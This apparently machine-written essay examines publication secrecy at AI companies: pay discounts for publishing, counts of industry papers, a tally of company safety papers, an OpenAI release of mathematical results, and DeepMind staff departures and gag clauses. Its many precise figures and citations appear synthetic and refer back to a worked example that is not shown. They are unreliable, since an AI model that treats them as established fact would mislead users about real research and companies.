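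By this reasoning, secrecy becomes more expensive as more companies adopt it, since an eighth closed job would raise the premium to 30 per cent. A company can avoid the expense by hiring people who care little about publishing. But in *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach warned that such a company may end up with less able staff, because the best scientists tend to care most about publishing.

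### Rewarding papers and products together

Some companies not only allow their scientists to publish but reward them for it. *Balancing Incentives in Pharmaceutical Research* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2004) examines why drug companies did this, using an argument by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. An employee with two tasks and limited time will shift effort towards whichever task earns more. If the researchers who compressed the chatbot receive a bonus that depends only on how cheaply it runs, they lose money every afternoon they spend checking whether it repeats private text. The company can reward both kinds of work. If it cannot measure one of them, it may do better to pay a flat salary, so that nobody loses money by doing the unmeasured task.

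Cockburn and colleagues wrote the scientist's pay as

fixed salary + s × (measured short-term output) + l × (measured long-term output).

A company that gets better at measuring long-term work can raise l, the reward for that work. It can then also raise s, the reward for short-term results, because doing so no longer draws as much effort away from long-term work. But if the company values long-term research more and still can't measure it, it might do best to reduce s and rely on salaries.

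The drug industry went through a change of this kind. Until the late 1970s, companies tested large numbers of compounds on animals. Managers could count the patentable compounds a team produced, but much of the deeper knowledge lay in individual chemists' experience. One researcher recognised a promising compound because it changed the way a rat's whiskers twitched. In 1978 Squibb announced captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that its scientists had found by testing compounds against a particular biological mechanism in test tubes. As other companies adopted this approach, more of the important knowledge was the kind that journals publish. Managers who couldn't judge the science could now rely on journal referees to judge it.

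Some companies began to promote scientists much as a university biology department would, based on their publications and letters from outside researchers. Others restricted publishing and discouraged basic research. Cockburn and colleagues used more than a hundred interviews at nine companies to give each company a yearly score from 1 to 5 for how much promotion depended on a scientist's reputation outside the company.

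Rewards for applied work usually went to a team, because perhaps four to seven scientists with doctorates worked together to produce a promising compound. Cockburn and colleagues therefore looked at whether a team's budget grew after a year in which it had filed more important patents than expected. They had confidential spending records for 1975 to 1990, when the average research programme cost $1.58 million a year. At companies that gave publication little weight in promotion, teams that beat expectations gained about $180,000 in budget relative to teams that fell short. The difference was more than $350,000 at companies that gave publication a lot of weight.

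The companies that rewarded papers most also rewarded patents most. This may only mean that some managers like strong incentives of every kind. To allow for that, Cockburn and colleagues compared the same research programmes before and after a company changed its promotion policy, and the association became stronger. But the sample included only five such changes. Managers may also have increased a budget because the patents revealed a promising field, rather than to reward the team. An earlier version of the paper, *Balancing Incentives* (1999), reported that companies that set their research budgets more centrally adjusted them less in response to success.

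Companies could in principle have avoided the problem by giving the two tasks to different people. Hoffmann-La Roche, for instance, set up a separate institute for fundamental biology. According to Cockburn and colleagues, few companies relied on such groups, which tended to publish many papers but contribute little to finding drugs.

The nearest equivalent to these team budgets in an AI company is compute allocation. A company could promote its researchers for their papers and give extra processors to teams that improve a product, and the two rewards would balance each other. Strict secrecy makes this harder because outside referees can't judge unpublished work, so managers have to assess long-term research on their own. If Holmström and Milgrom are right, a secretive company should weaken its rewards for product work too, or expect its researchers to shift their effort towards the product.

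### Twelve machine-learning researchers

Work's 2016 interviews cover the relevant field but give no figures for how much pay scientists give up to publish. The interviewees lived in the United States, Canada and Britain, and all had doctorates. Some worked at universities and others at companies, and several had moved between the two. Most agreed to talk only if Work withheld their employer's name.

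The interviewee whose employer paid a bonus for papers said that new product features still came first. The bonus may have kept some effort on research, as the drug companies' promotion policies did. Publishing was a more distant prospect at start-ups, and one researcher called it the "prize" for the company's success.

Some researchers had divided loyalties. One cared about their employer only enough to want it to survive and keep them in a job, and hoped never to really care about user experience. Another felt vaguely guilty about working for a large corporation and thought academia was nobler. A third had chosen their company partly because it let them keep telling other researchers what they were working on.

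But the same people had good scientific reasons to be in industry, where they had more data and computing power and no grant applications to write. Many said their research had hardly changed when they moved. In 2016 the larger companies generally let such people publish, so they did not have to choose between science and pay.

### What a paper is worth in an AI career

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked AI researchers Sauermann and Roach's question. But Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, measured something closely related, how a published paper affects a researcher's next job. They used the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that makes public both accepted and rejected papers, along with the referees' scores. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017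 and 2020, they compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories.

An accepted paper raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. If a job at one of those companies pays $100,000 a year more than the alternative, a 5-point increase is worth $5,000 a year on average. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. Acceptance made male students more likely to join the large companies and female students more likely to get a tenure-track university post.

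A researcher with no taste for science might therefore still accept lower pay to publish. Williams makes the same point about Stern's biologists, who may have wanted a public record to show later employers. In the 2011 working paper, Sauermann and Roach found that scientists cited the chance to move to a better-paid job as one reason for publishing.

A scientist's reason for publishing matters to an employer. One who publishes to build a career may accept lower pay now but, as Sauermann and Roach point out, ask for more later or leave for another company. A company can also satisfy that scientist in other ways, such as a high enough salary or public credit on a famous product, but these do little for someone who wants the knowledge itself to be public.

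### A fifth of an AI salary

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. Between 2011 and 2021, male researchers in industry earned an average of about $158,000 a year in 2015 dollars, and female researchers about $113,000. Earnings at the top 1 per cent rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021.

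Applied to an ordinary salary of $150,000, a 20 per cent discount is $30,000 a year. Applied to $1.94 million, it is $388,000.

The first figure is believable, but the second depends on an assumption that nobody has tested at such salaries. Stern's model assumes that the value a scientist puts on publishing rises in proportion to ability, so the discount is the same percentage for everyone. If publishing is worth a fixed $30,000 to each researcher, the discount at the top is only about 1.5 per cent and would be hard to detect among the other terms of the contract. A large discount is possible, because people who earn nearly $2 million can probably spare a fifth of it more easily than people who earn $150,000, and Sauermann and Roach found that the candidates who rated their own ability highest wanted the most pay to give up publishing. But a researcher at the top of the profession may already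 be so well known that another paper adds little.

Akcigit and colleagues also found that when academics moved permanently to industry, their earnings rose by 63 per cent relative to similar academics who changed jobs within academia, while their output of papers fell by 65 per cent. The move usually also changes the work and the resources available for it, and the people who move may be those who mind least about publishing, so the 63 per cent should not be treated as pay for giving up papers.

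The direction of Stern's result probably carries over to AI, because a published paper clearly helps an AI researcher's career and at least some researchers care about publishing for its own sake. The size of the effect is much less certain. Stern measured starting salaries, but shares can make up much of the pay of the most sought-after AI researchers. The biologists' employers could also often patent a discovery before publication, so they had less to lose by allowing it than an AI company would.

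Very high pay can make the discount large enough to affect whether a company allows publishing. Suppose that publishing one paper a year would cost a company $1 million in lost advantage. Three ordinary researchers who each accept $30,000 less save it $90,000, a small fraction of the loss. Three top researchers who each accept $388,000 less save it $1.16 million, so the company does better to let them publish. If the discount is $30,000 per researcher regardless of pay, the company should refuse in both cases.

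This calculation assumes that the company continues to let its researchers publish. A researcher who took $120,000 at an open laboratory instead of $150,000 at a closed one would still be giving up $30,000 a year if the open laboratory stopped allowing papers in the fourth year.

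## Counts of papers from AI companies

If a company stops allowing its researchers to publish, it should produce fewer papers, and outsiders can count papers without the company's help. Several groups have counted AI companies' papers, and they broadly agree that companies' share of published AI research grew quickly after 2012, peaked around 2020 and then declined. Greater secrecy could explain the decline, but so could several more ordinary changes.

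### Shares at the main conferences

Most counts start with the large annual conferences. Ahmed and Wahed measured the rise in company publishing using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They used the conferences outside AI, which deep learning had hardly affected, to estimate how much companies would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. Large technology companies published about 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate. Across all the conferences, they averaged only 23 papers a year per conference.

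*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of the decline. The team used a language model to read all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and counted a paper as industry work if at least one author worked for a company. In a hand-checked sample of 160 papers, the model classified about 96 per cent correctly on this measure. Among papers reporting empirical research, the industry share peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably.

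Companies' share of papers can fall while the number they publish rises. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024. If companies contributed to, for example, 30 per cent of the 2021 papers, that was about 1,985 papers. If their share then fell to 17 per cent by 2024, they would still have published slightly more, about 2,044. Coakley and colleagues write at one point that the number of industry papers declined, but the chart they refer to shows percentages.

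Joint papers by companies and universities followed a similar course. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) found 1,919 joint papers among 20,549 from two of the same five conferences. The joint share was flat until 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021 and then fell. But these two conferences provide little evidence about some of the companies that matter most here. Google had 57 joint papers, while Microsoft's research laboratory in China had 612 and the Chinese company Alibaba had 544.

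Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted papers funded by companies rather than papers written by company employees. They identified corporate funders from the acknowledgements in papers from ten conferences. The share of papers with such funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022, the last year in their data.

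Counting papers by funding gives a different set from counting them by affiliation. A professor's paper that acknowledges a Google grant counts as industry-funded, even though the professor doesn't work for a company. A paper by Google employees may name no funder, because the company pays their salaries, and it then probably counts as unfunded. The fall from 11 to 9 per cent may therefore reflect companies' grants to academics more than publication review. The sample also leaves out NeurIPS, the largest of the five conferences in the other study, because the database did not cover it.

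Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were moving to cheaper and faster outlets. Meta, for example, released its report on the LLaMA language model as a preprint, a paper that authors post online without waiting for peer review, and OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its own website. A count of conference papers would miss both. These are only two examples, and nobody seems to have measured how much work moved this way. Gnewuch and Ruas also mention that companies were cutting costs, which could have reduced their funding for conference papers without any change in secrecy.

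### What industry papers disclose

Coakley and colleagues also recorded whether each paper gave seven kinds of information that help other people repeat an experiment, such as the code, the data and the hardware. Documentation improved across the field, and the share of empirical papers with both code and open data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024. Academic papers were usually better documented until 2017. Industry papers have been ahead on more of the seven items since 2018, although the difference over the whole period was small enough to be due to chance.

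This seems to count against the view that companies have become secretive, but it matters which items they disclose. At all five conferences in 2024, industry papers were more likely to explain how the researchers had divided their data between training and testing, while papers by academics alone were more likely to share code and set out the algorithm step by step, which are probably the items a competitor would want most.

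Stricter publication review could make a company's papers look more open. Suppose a company publishes 100 papers a year. Forty describe methods used in its products and never include code, while 45 of the other 60 include it. The company shares code with 45 per cent of its papers. If it then withholds the 40 product papers, the figure rises to 75 per cent, although it has released no more code. Coakley and colleagues suggest something similar. They think the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic research by people with academic training, and that the code for these papers may no longer give the company a competitive advantage.

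### Citations

*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) compared about a decade of AI publications by companies and universities, including work from journals and smaller conferences. Universities produced the vast majority, but papers with a company author received significantly more citations and considerably more attention in the news and on social media. In Gnewuch and Ruas's sample for 2018 to 2022, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no acknowledged funding.

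They also report that 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, against 4 per cent of those with public or non-profit funding. The comparison favours industry-funded papers because each group's threshold for "highly cited" was its own h-index, the largest number h for which the group has h papers with at least h citations each. Industry-funded papers needed at least 570 citations to qualify, compared with 893 for papers in the much larger public and non-profit group.

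High citation counts suggest that outsiders would lose a lot if companies stopped publishing, but they don't necessarily show that company research is better. Researchers cite Meta's PyTorch paper, for instance, because they use the free software it describes. Companies also often hire people who are already well known.

The trend is more useful for judging secrecy. Between 2019 and 2022, papers at the ten conferences became more likely to cite industry-funded work, even as its share of all papers began to fall. If companies had already been holding back their most useful research, one might expect the reverse. But the research most useful to a competitor isn't always the most cited, and most reports of tighter review concern the years after 2022.

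### Company by company

A count for the whole industry can hide a sharp change at one company. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It divided credit by author, so if two of a paper's four authors were from OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half the paper and half its citations.

| Company | Citations per paper | Papers | Total citations |
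|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |

Some of the differences come from how Strauss and colleagues found the papers. OpenAlex, the public database behind most of the count, contained none of Anthropic's papers, so the team collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites and included research blog posts. They did not do this for Meta, so its total of 64 is probably too low. OpenAI's citation total also seems to leave out a paper on training language models with human feedback that had about 13,000 citations.

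Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a broad decline in publications between 2023 and 2024, which was particularly steep at Google DeepMind. They point to press reports that the laboratory was restricting papers for competitive reasons, and to its new responsibility for Google's Gemini products. Slow or patchy indexing in the database may account for part of the broad decline, since the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 36 per cent more papers in 2024 than in 2023, and interest in language models showed little sign of fading. But indexing would not easily explain why Google DeepMind's output fell more steeply than the others'.

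Only scattered company figures exist for 2025. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions that year. According to IntuitionLabs, Google reported 175 accepted papers, which would be 3.3 per cent of those accepted. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 550 entries for Google, behind Tsinghua University with 859 and Peking University with 607. The site doesn't give the unit, but it probably counts authors, so a paper by three Google employees would add three. Comparing the 550 with an earlier count of papers could make Google's output appear to have risen sharply.

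*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) analysed all the accepted papers and noted that many leading authors now hold positions at both a university and a large AI laboratory. Whether their papers count as academic or corporate depends on the counting rules. No comparable company-by-company count for 2026 seems to have appeared yet.

### Safety papers

Counts by subject can show whether companies publish some kinds of research more readily than others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. All of them are about developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse.

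| Area of research | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness: keeping a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
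| Unlearning: making a model worse at dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Models built to misbehave so that researchers can study them | 1 |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control of AI systems that may not share their developer's aims | 0 |

Because some research stays unpublished, Delaney and colleagues also considered how each area would benefit a company's reputation, regulatory compliance and product usefulness. Training with human feedback helps with all three, because it makes a chatbot less offensive and much more helpful. The commercial case for interpretability is less direct. It impresses technical recruits, and it may help a company satisfy rules that require it to explain automated decisions. But Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so the high count may reflect that company's history more than any general incentive.

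Safety evaluations let a company show regulators and customers that a model is safe, but a company that designs its own tests has a reason to make them easy. Work on power-seeking is less attractive commercially, because a remedy might also make an AI agent worse at long, complicated tasks. Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to progress slowly unless governments, universities or charities supported them: safety by design, models built to misbehave, and interactions between AI systems.

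The count of robustness papers is especially hard to interpret. Research on resisting attacks can also help attackers, so a company may do far more of it than it publishes.

No later study seems to have tested the prediction by repeating this count with the same companies and categories. The closest is a count by Strauss and colleagues, who also searched for papers on risks that arise once people use a system. They found 8 company papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from six leading American universities. On behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, they found 6 from companies and 16 from the universities. They conclude that companies severely neglect such risks and blame commercial incentives. But the counts show only that companies publish little about these risks, since a company might have studied persuasion at length without publishing its findings.

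Embarrassment can't be the whole explanation either. The companies wrote 24 papers on factual and coding errors and the universities wrote 28, although the universities wrote more than twice as many papers overall. These errors are faults in the companies' own products, but customers notice them, so a company gains from being seen to fix them.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that interpretability and related work fell from 56 per cent of safety papers across the field in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025, while work on attacks, defences and limits on what models can do grew from 18 to 60 per cent. A company whose share of interpretability papers has fallen may just be following this trend.

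### Hundreds of results from a secret model

A company can publish many results while revealing very little about how it produced them. OpenAI did this on 6 October 2026, when it released a collection of mathematical results from a model it had not made public. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the collection contained 722 papers in 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

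Mathematics suits this kind of release because a reader can check a proof without knowing where it came from. For many of the results, OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof.

OpenAI disclosed some details of how it obtained the proofs. Those listed in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* include ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used and statistics on the problems attempted. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by OpenAI's paid ChatGPT Pro service. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

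OpenAI had disclosed less two months earlier, when it released solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the release contained 249 pages of manuscripts, Lean proofs of all ten results and model-written explanations of the reasoning. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 a problem, but Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

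The number of failures matters because ten solutions from twenty attempts would suggest a very different model from ten out of ten thousand. If each of October's 372 groups corresponds to one problem, the model fully solved or made substantial progress on about 9 per cent of the problems it received. The results include both, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

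All these details concern how OpenAI used the model. The October announcement did not explain how OpenAI had trained it, and the company kept the weights, though it said it was working to release the model responsibly. Mathematicians therefore received new proofs whose techniques they can reuse, while rival laboratories received mainly a result. Still, if one agent with one prompt and a few hours of computing is usually enough, rivals can infer that the ability probably lies in the model itself and not in an elaborate arrangement of many agents.

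The release would also distort any simple count. Its 722 papers are more than eleven times the 64 that Strauss and colleagues credited to OpenAI for over five years of work on generative AI. A count of conference papers would include none of them, because OpenAI put them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They would also do little for a researcher who needs a publication record, because OpenAI argued in its August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, that it would be misleading to claim human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean.

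### Telling secrecy from a change of venue

These counts don't show why a company's total falls. If its conference papers drop from 100 to 60 a year, the company may have posted the other 40 on its website or withheld them, or its staff may have finished fewer projects.

Better public data would help show whether AI companies are publishing less research or publishing it elsewhere. For each company, an analyst would need to list every conference paper, preprint, technical report, research blog post and system card (a document issued with a new model to describe its tests and risks) over several years, merge the duplicates and compare the total with the number of research staff. If output per researcher held steady while conference papers declined, the work had mostly moved to other venues. A decline in every venue would make secrecy a more likely explanation, though moving staff to product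 work would look the same in the data.

The list would also have to record what each document reveals. A company that replaces a ten-page paper on its training method with a ten-page system card has kept its count steady but withheld the method. The seven items Coakley and colleagues looked for would be a reasonable start, if someone applied them to preprints and company reports as well as conference papers.

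An embargoed paper should look slightly out of date when it appears, so dates could help to detect embargoes. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the references in industry-funded papers were on average 4.8 years old, compared with 5.0 years in unfunded papers. A six-month embargo would add half a year to a paper's average if its references weren't updated, which is more than the 0.2-year gap between the two groups. Authors can easily add a few recent references before release, but they are less likely to repeat all their experiments, so the age of the AI models they tested would be a better clue. Outsiders could measure it now.

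Only the companies have the most direct evidence. They could publish how many papers entered publication review each year, how many the reviewers approved, delayed or refused, and how long the decisions took. If the Google staff group's figure for late approvals was right, the group must have drawn on some record of this kind. Yearly totals would reveal no technical secrets, but they would leave out papers that researchers never wrote because they expected a refusal.

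## Staff movement and employment contracts

A researcher whose company won't let them publish can look for another job. Outsiders can often see when researchers change jobs, because researchers list their employer on their papers and online profiles. Contracts limit what departing employees can take with them and what they can say about their old job.

### From universities to companies

During the 2010s the main worry was that companies were hiring away too many university researchers. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, tracked 60,701 researchers through the affiliations printed on 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020. About 8 per cent of the researchers moved from academia to industry. At the five top-ranked universities, a quarter of AI researchers' job moves were to companies.

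Researchers who worked on deep learning were about three-quarters more likely than others to move in a given year. The difference fell to about a fifth once Jurowetzki and colleagues controlled for citations, number of papers and links with other researchers. Companies therefore seem to have been looking for influential researchers as much as for expertise in deep learning.

They also matched each researcher who moved to a company with a similar one who stayed in academia. After the move, researchers rose about 8 percentage points relative to their matches in a yearly ranking by citations, then lost 0.7 of a point a year. At that rate the advantage lasts a little over ten years. The decline might come from company policies that steer researchers towards work of less interest to outsiders, or from burnout. The method can't detect the strongest effect secrecy could have, which is to stop someone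 publishing altogether. It identified moves by the employer named on a researcher's papers, so it missed anyone who joined a company and never published again.

Permission to publish helped companies compete with universities for researchers. Today's AI companies also recruit heavily from one another, so a company that restricts publishing may lose fewer researchers if its rivals do the same.

### Arrivals and departures at DeepMind

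*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, excluding managers, executives and interns. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, that number had fallen to about two.

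| Company | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Share of DeepMind's leavers who went there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 14% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not given | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | |

The last column covers people who left in the 12 months before the analysis. The other 40 per cent went elsewhere.

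A high ratio can mean that few people leave or that the company is hiring quickly. Two companies with 100 staff that each lose ten in a year will have ratios of 2 and 15 if one hires 20 people and the other hires 150, even though their staff are equally likely to leave. Growth probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. At the rates in the table, a company that started the year with 100 people would lose about seven if it were like Anthropic and 27 if it were like DeepMind. The 27 may be too high, because the growth rates may average several years and DeepMind has probably grown more slowly recently.

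DeepMind's starting ratio may also be too high. Google announced the merger of DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, at the start of the quarter in which Zeki found 12 arrivals per departure. Brain's researchers would have started listing DeepMind as their employer around then, and Nolan doesn't report whether Zeki counted them as new hires.

In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Hiring across the sector grew by 23 per cent a year. If it grew that fast in this region, DeepMind's share would have fallen to about 26 per cent even with steady hiring. The larger fall suggests that DeepMind hired roughly 30 per cent fewer people there in 2025–26 than in 2022–23.

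Some of the other figures are less alarming than they sound. Nolan describes a "net loss" in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, because specialists in them made up 19.2 per cent of leavers and only 15.6 per cent of joiners. But if DeepMind hired two people for each one it lost, about 31 such specialists joined for every 19 who left, though the newcomers may be less experienced. Of the 29 researchers named on the 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, 13 have since left. That is about 11 per cent a year, which isn't obviously high for such sought-after people.

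### Whether publication rules drove people away

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that DeepMind's position worsened as it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the change may have weakened one of its main attractions. The timing is weak evidence that the rules caused the decline, because the merger and the turn towards Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, came in the same period. Nolan also gives the ratio for only two dates, more than three years apart. The embargo became public between them, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the ratio fell faster afterwards.

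Where people went suggests that wanting to publish wasn't their main reason for leaving. Anthropic was the most popular destination and had the highest ratio of arrivals to departures, yet it says it generally withholds capabilities research. OpenAI isn't known for disclosing its methods either. In Europe and the neighbouring regions, Anthropic gained the most from DeepMind's decline, along with Mistral, a French company that has released the weights of many of its models. The companies that gained staff weren't consistently the more open ones, although a safety researcher who moved to Anthropic could still expect to publish.

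Zeki's suggestion could still hold in a weaker form. Suppose DeepMind pays a researcher $500,000 and a secretive rival offers $600,000. A researcher who values DeepMind's freedom to publish at $150,000 would stay, but would leave if an embargo reduced that value to $50,000, even though they would not publish more at the rival. The embargo and the extra $100,000 would both have contributed to the departure.

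The fields that researchers left are consistent with the embargo driving departures. DeepMind had a net loss of researchers in language models, where its embargo applied, and a net gain in robotics and the use of machine learning for science. But rivals also paid most for people who could build language models. In 2025, the year the embargo became public, pay packages for the most elite researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). Even with monthly departure figures for each field, it would be hard to separate the effect of the embargo from that of pay.

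Staff who left could also expect to gain from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which were then preparing to go public. Google's shares were already publicly traded, so its staff could not expect a similar jump in value.

Another complaint was about the work itself. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who arrived before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 authors over the previous year, some of them to Gemini. A researcher reassigned in this way might leave even if DeepMind approved all their papers.

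Delays to Google's models may have been both a cause and a result of departures. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and that some people at the company partly blamed low morale. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted a DeepMind engineer who said that Google generally responds to failure by reorganising on a huge scale and reallocating computing power. Researchers whose projects lost computing power would then have another reason to leave.

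Google's contract with the American defence department led some people to leave for reasons unconnected with publishing. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees had signed a letter against the deal, and that 98 per cent backed the bid to unionise in a vote of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind. That vote is weak evidence of what other staff thought. A former employee explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that they couldn't stay in good conscience after Google signed without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic had refused such a deal, which may have made it more attractive to people with the same objection. The contract came too late to explain why DeepMind's position had been slipping since 2023.

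Tighter publication rules therefore probably made some people easier to recruit, but the Zeki data give no good reason to think the rules mattered more than money or the move to product work. The five current and former employees Nolan interviewed didn't give publishing as a main reason for the recent departures.

### Garden leave and confidentiality

If a company stops a paper from being published, the researchers who wrote it can still take much of the same knowledge to a rival. Garden leave, a paid period after resignation during which a person may not work for a rival, delays this. Al-Sibai reports in *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around* that some of DeepMind's British staff have to wait six months, and a smaller number up to a year.

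Garden leave can make refusing publication more profitable. In the earlier worked example, secrecy was worth 240 to the chatbot company if rivals needed two years to find its compression method, but only 60 if an author left and rebuilt it at a competitor by the sixth month. If the author must first spend six months on garden leave, the competitor gets the method in the twelfth month and secrecy is worth 120, slightly more than the 115 from a six-month embargo. A year's leave raises the value of secrecy to 180. These figures leave out the salary the company pays the author during the leave, but that may be small compared with the value of an important method.

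Non-competes also hurt researchers, even those on full pay. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) quotes a former DeepMind employee who asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" The wait is worse for someone whose recent work was secret, because they come off a year's leave with no recent papers to show. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who now leads AI work at Microsoft, said that DeepMind staff wrote every week asking how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. De Freitas urged them not to sign such contracts, though Microsoft, as a rival, could also hire them more easily if they didn't. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively.

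Whether an employer can enforce a non-compete clause depends heavily on where the person works. California, where Google has its headquarters, doesn't enforce these clauses, and since 2023 its ban has covered agreements made elsewhere. British courts may uphold them if they are reasonable, so some researchers in Britain have considered moving to California. Google can keep a secret longer if only people working in London know it.

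Garden leave may also have hidden some of the latest departures from Zeki's data, because a researcher who resigned in early 2026 might have kept listing DeepMind as their employer until the leave ended.

Confidentiality terms restrict what people may reveal or use, and they usually continue after the job ends. Courts generally let employees take their skill and general knowledge to a new job, but not their former employer's trade secrets. The researcher who developed the compression method couldn't take the code or the experimental records to a rival. But they would know that the method works and which alternatives failed, and they could hardly avoid using that knowledge when deciding what to try first. Such a breach is hard to prove, and garden leave avoids the need to prove it by letting the knowledge go out of date.

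Confidentiality terms also extend publication review past the end of employment. Without them, a researcher could resign after the company refused a paper and publish the same results from a university. A former employee can still study the question again using public models, but the new work may take months and can't include anything that only the company could measure.

### A lifetime ban on criticism

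A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer, even if every fact behind the criticism is public. It does not protect the company's techniques. Suppose one of the chatbot researchers leaves after reviewers remove the section on private text. The confidentiality terms stop the researcher from revealing the experiment. A non-disparagement clause could also stop them from saying that the company is careless about privacy, although any outsider who tests the chatbot is free to say so.

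In November 2026, staff at DeepMind in Britain challenged a lifetime clause of this kind. Two researchers had resigned the month before over Google's military work, prompting colleagues to check their own contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) reports that dozens of people joined an internal discussion group about the clause, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee argued that the public often learns about the harms of AI only from people inside the companies.

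Google replied that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and didn't plan to enforce the clause after people left. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported that the company had started removing it from new contracts but had not changed existing ones. The details come from a single Washington Post report, which relied on anonymous staff for the employees' side.

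Until Google releases its existing staff from the clause, they have to rely on a spokesperson's statement, which later management could abandon. If the company will never use the clause, it loses almost nothing by releasing them, and one letter to all of them would probably be enough. "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people," one employee said. Google may not have intended that, since companies often copy old terms into contracts without much thought, but a researcher who can't afford a lawsuit may stay quiet anyway.

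British law voids any contract term that would prevent a worker from making certain disclosures in the public interest. This protection mostly helps people who report wrongdoing to their employer or a regulator, and going to the press is harder to defend. A researcher who merely thinks the company is moving too fast may have no wrongdoing to report.

### What scarce researchers can ask for

Companies impose these terms on people they badly need to keep. Curi describes the favourable treatment that the most sought-after researchers receive, including generous vesting schedules and considerable freedom to post their views online. Shares vest when they become the employee's to keep. If a researcher receives $4 million in shares that vest in equal parts over four years and leaves after one year, they give up $3 million, and a rival may have to compensate them for the loss. A retention award,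 which is extra pay for staying until a certain date, works the same way. In California, a company can use one to discourage a move that it can't forbid. A researcher who negotiates faster vesting gives up less by leaving, which makes it harder for the company to keep them.

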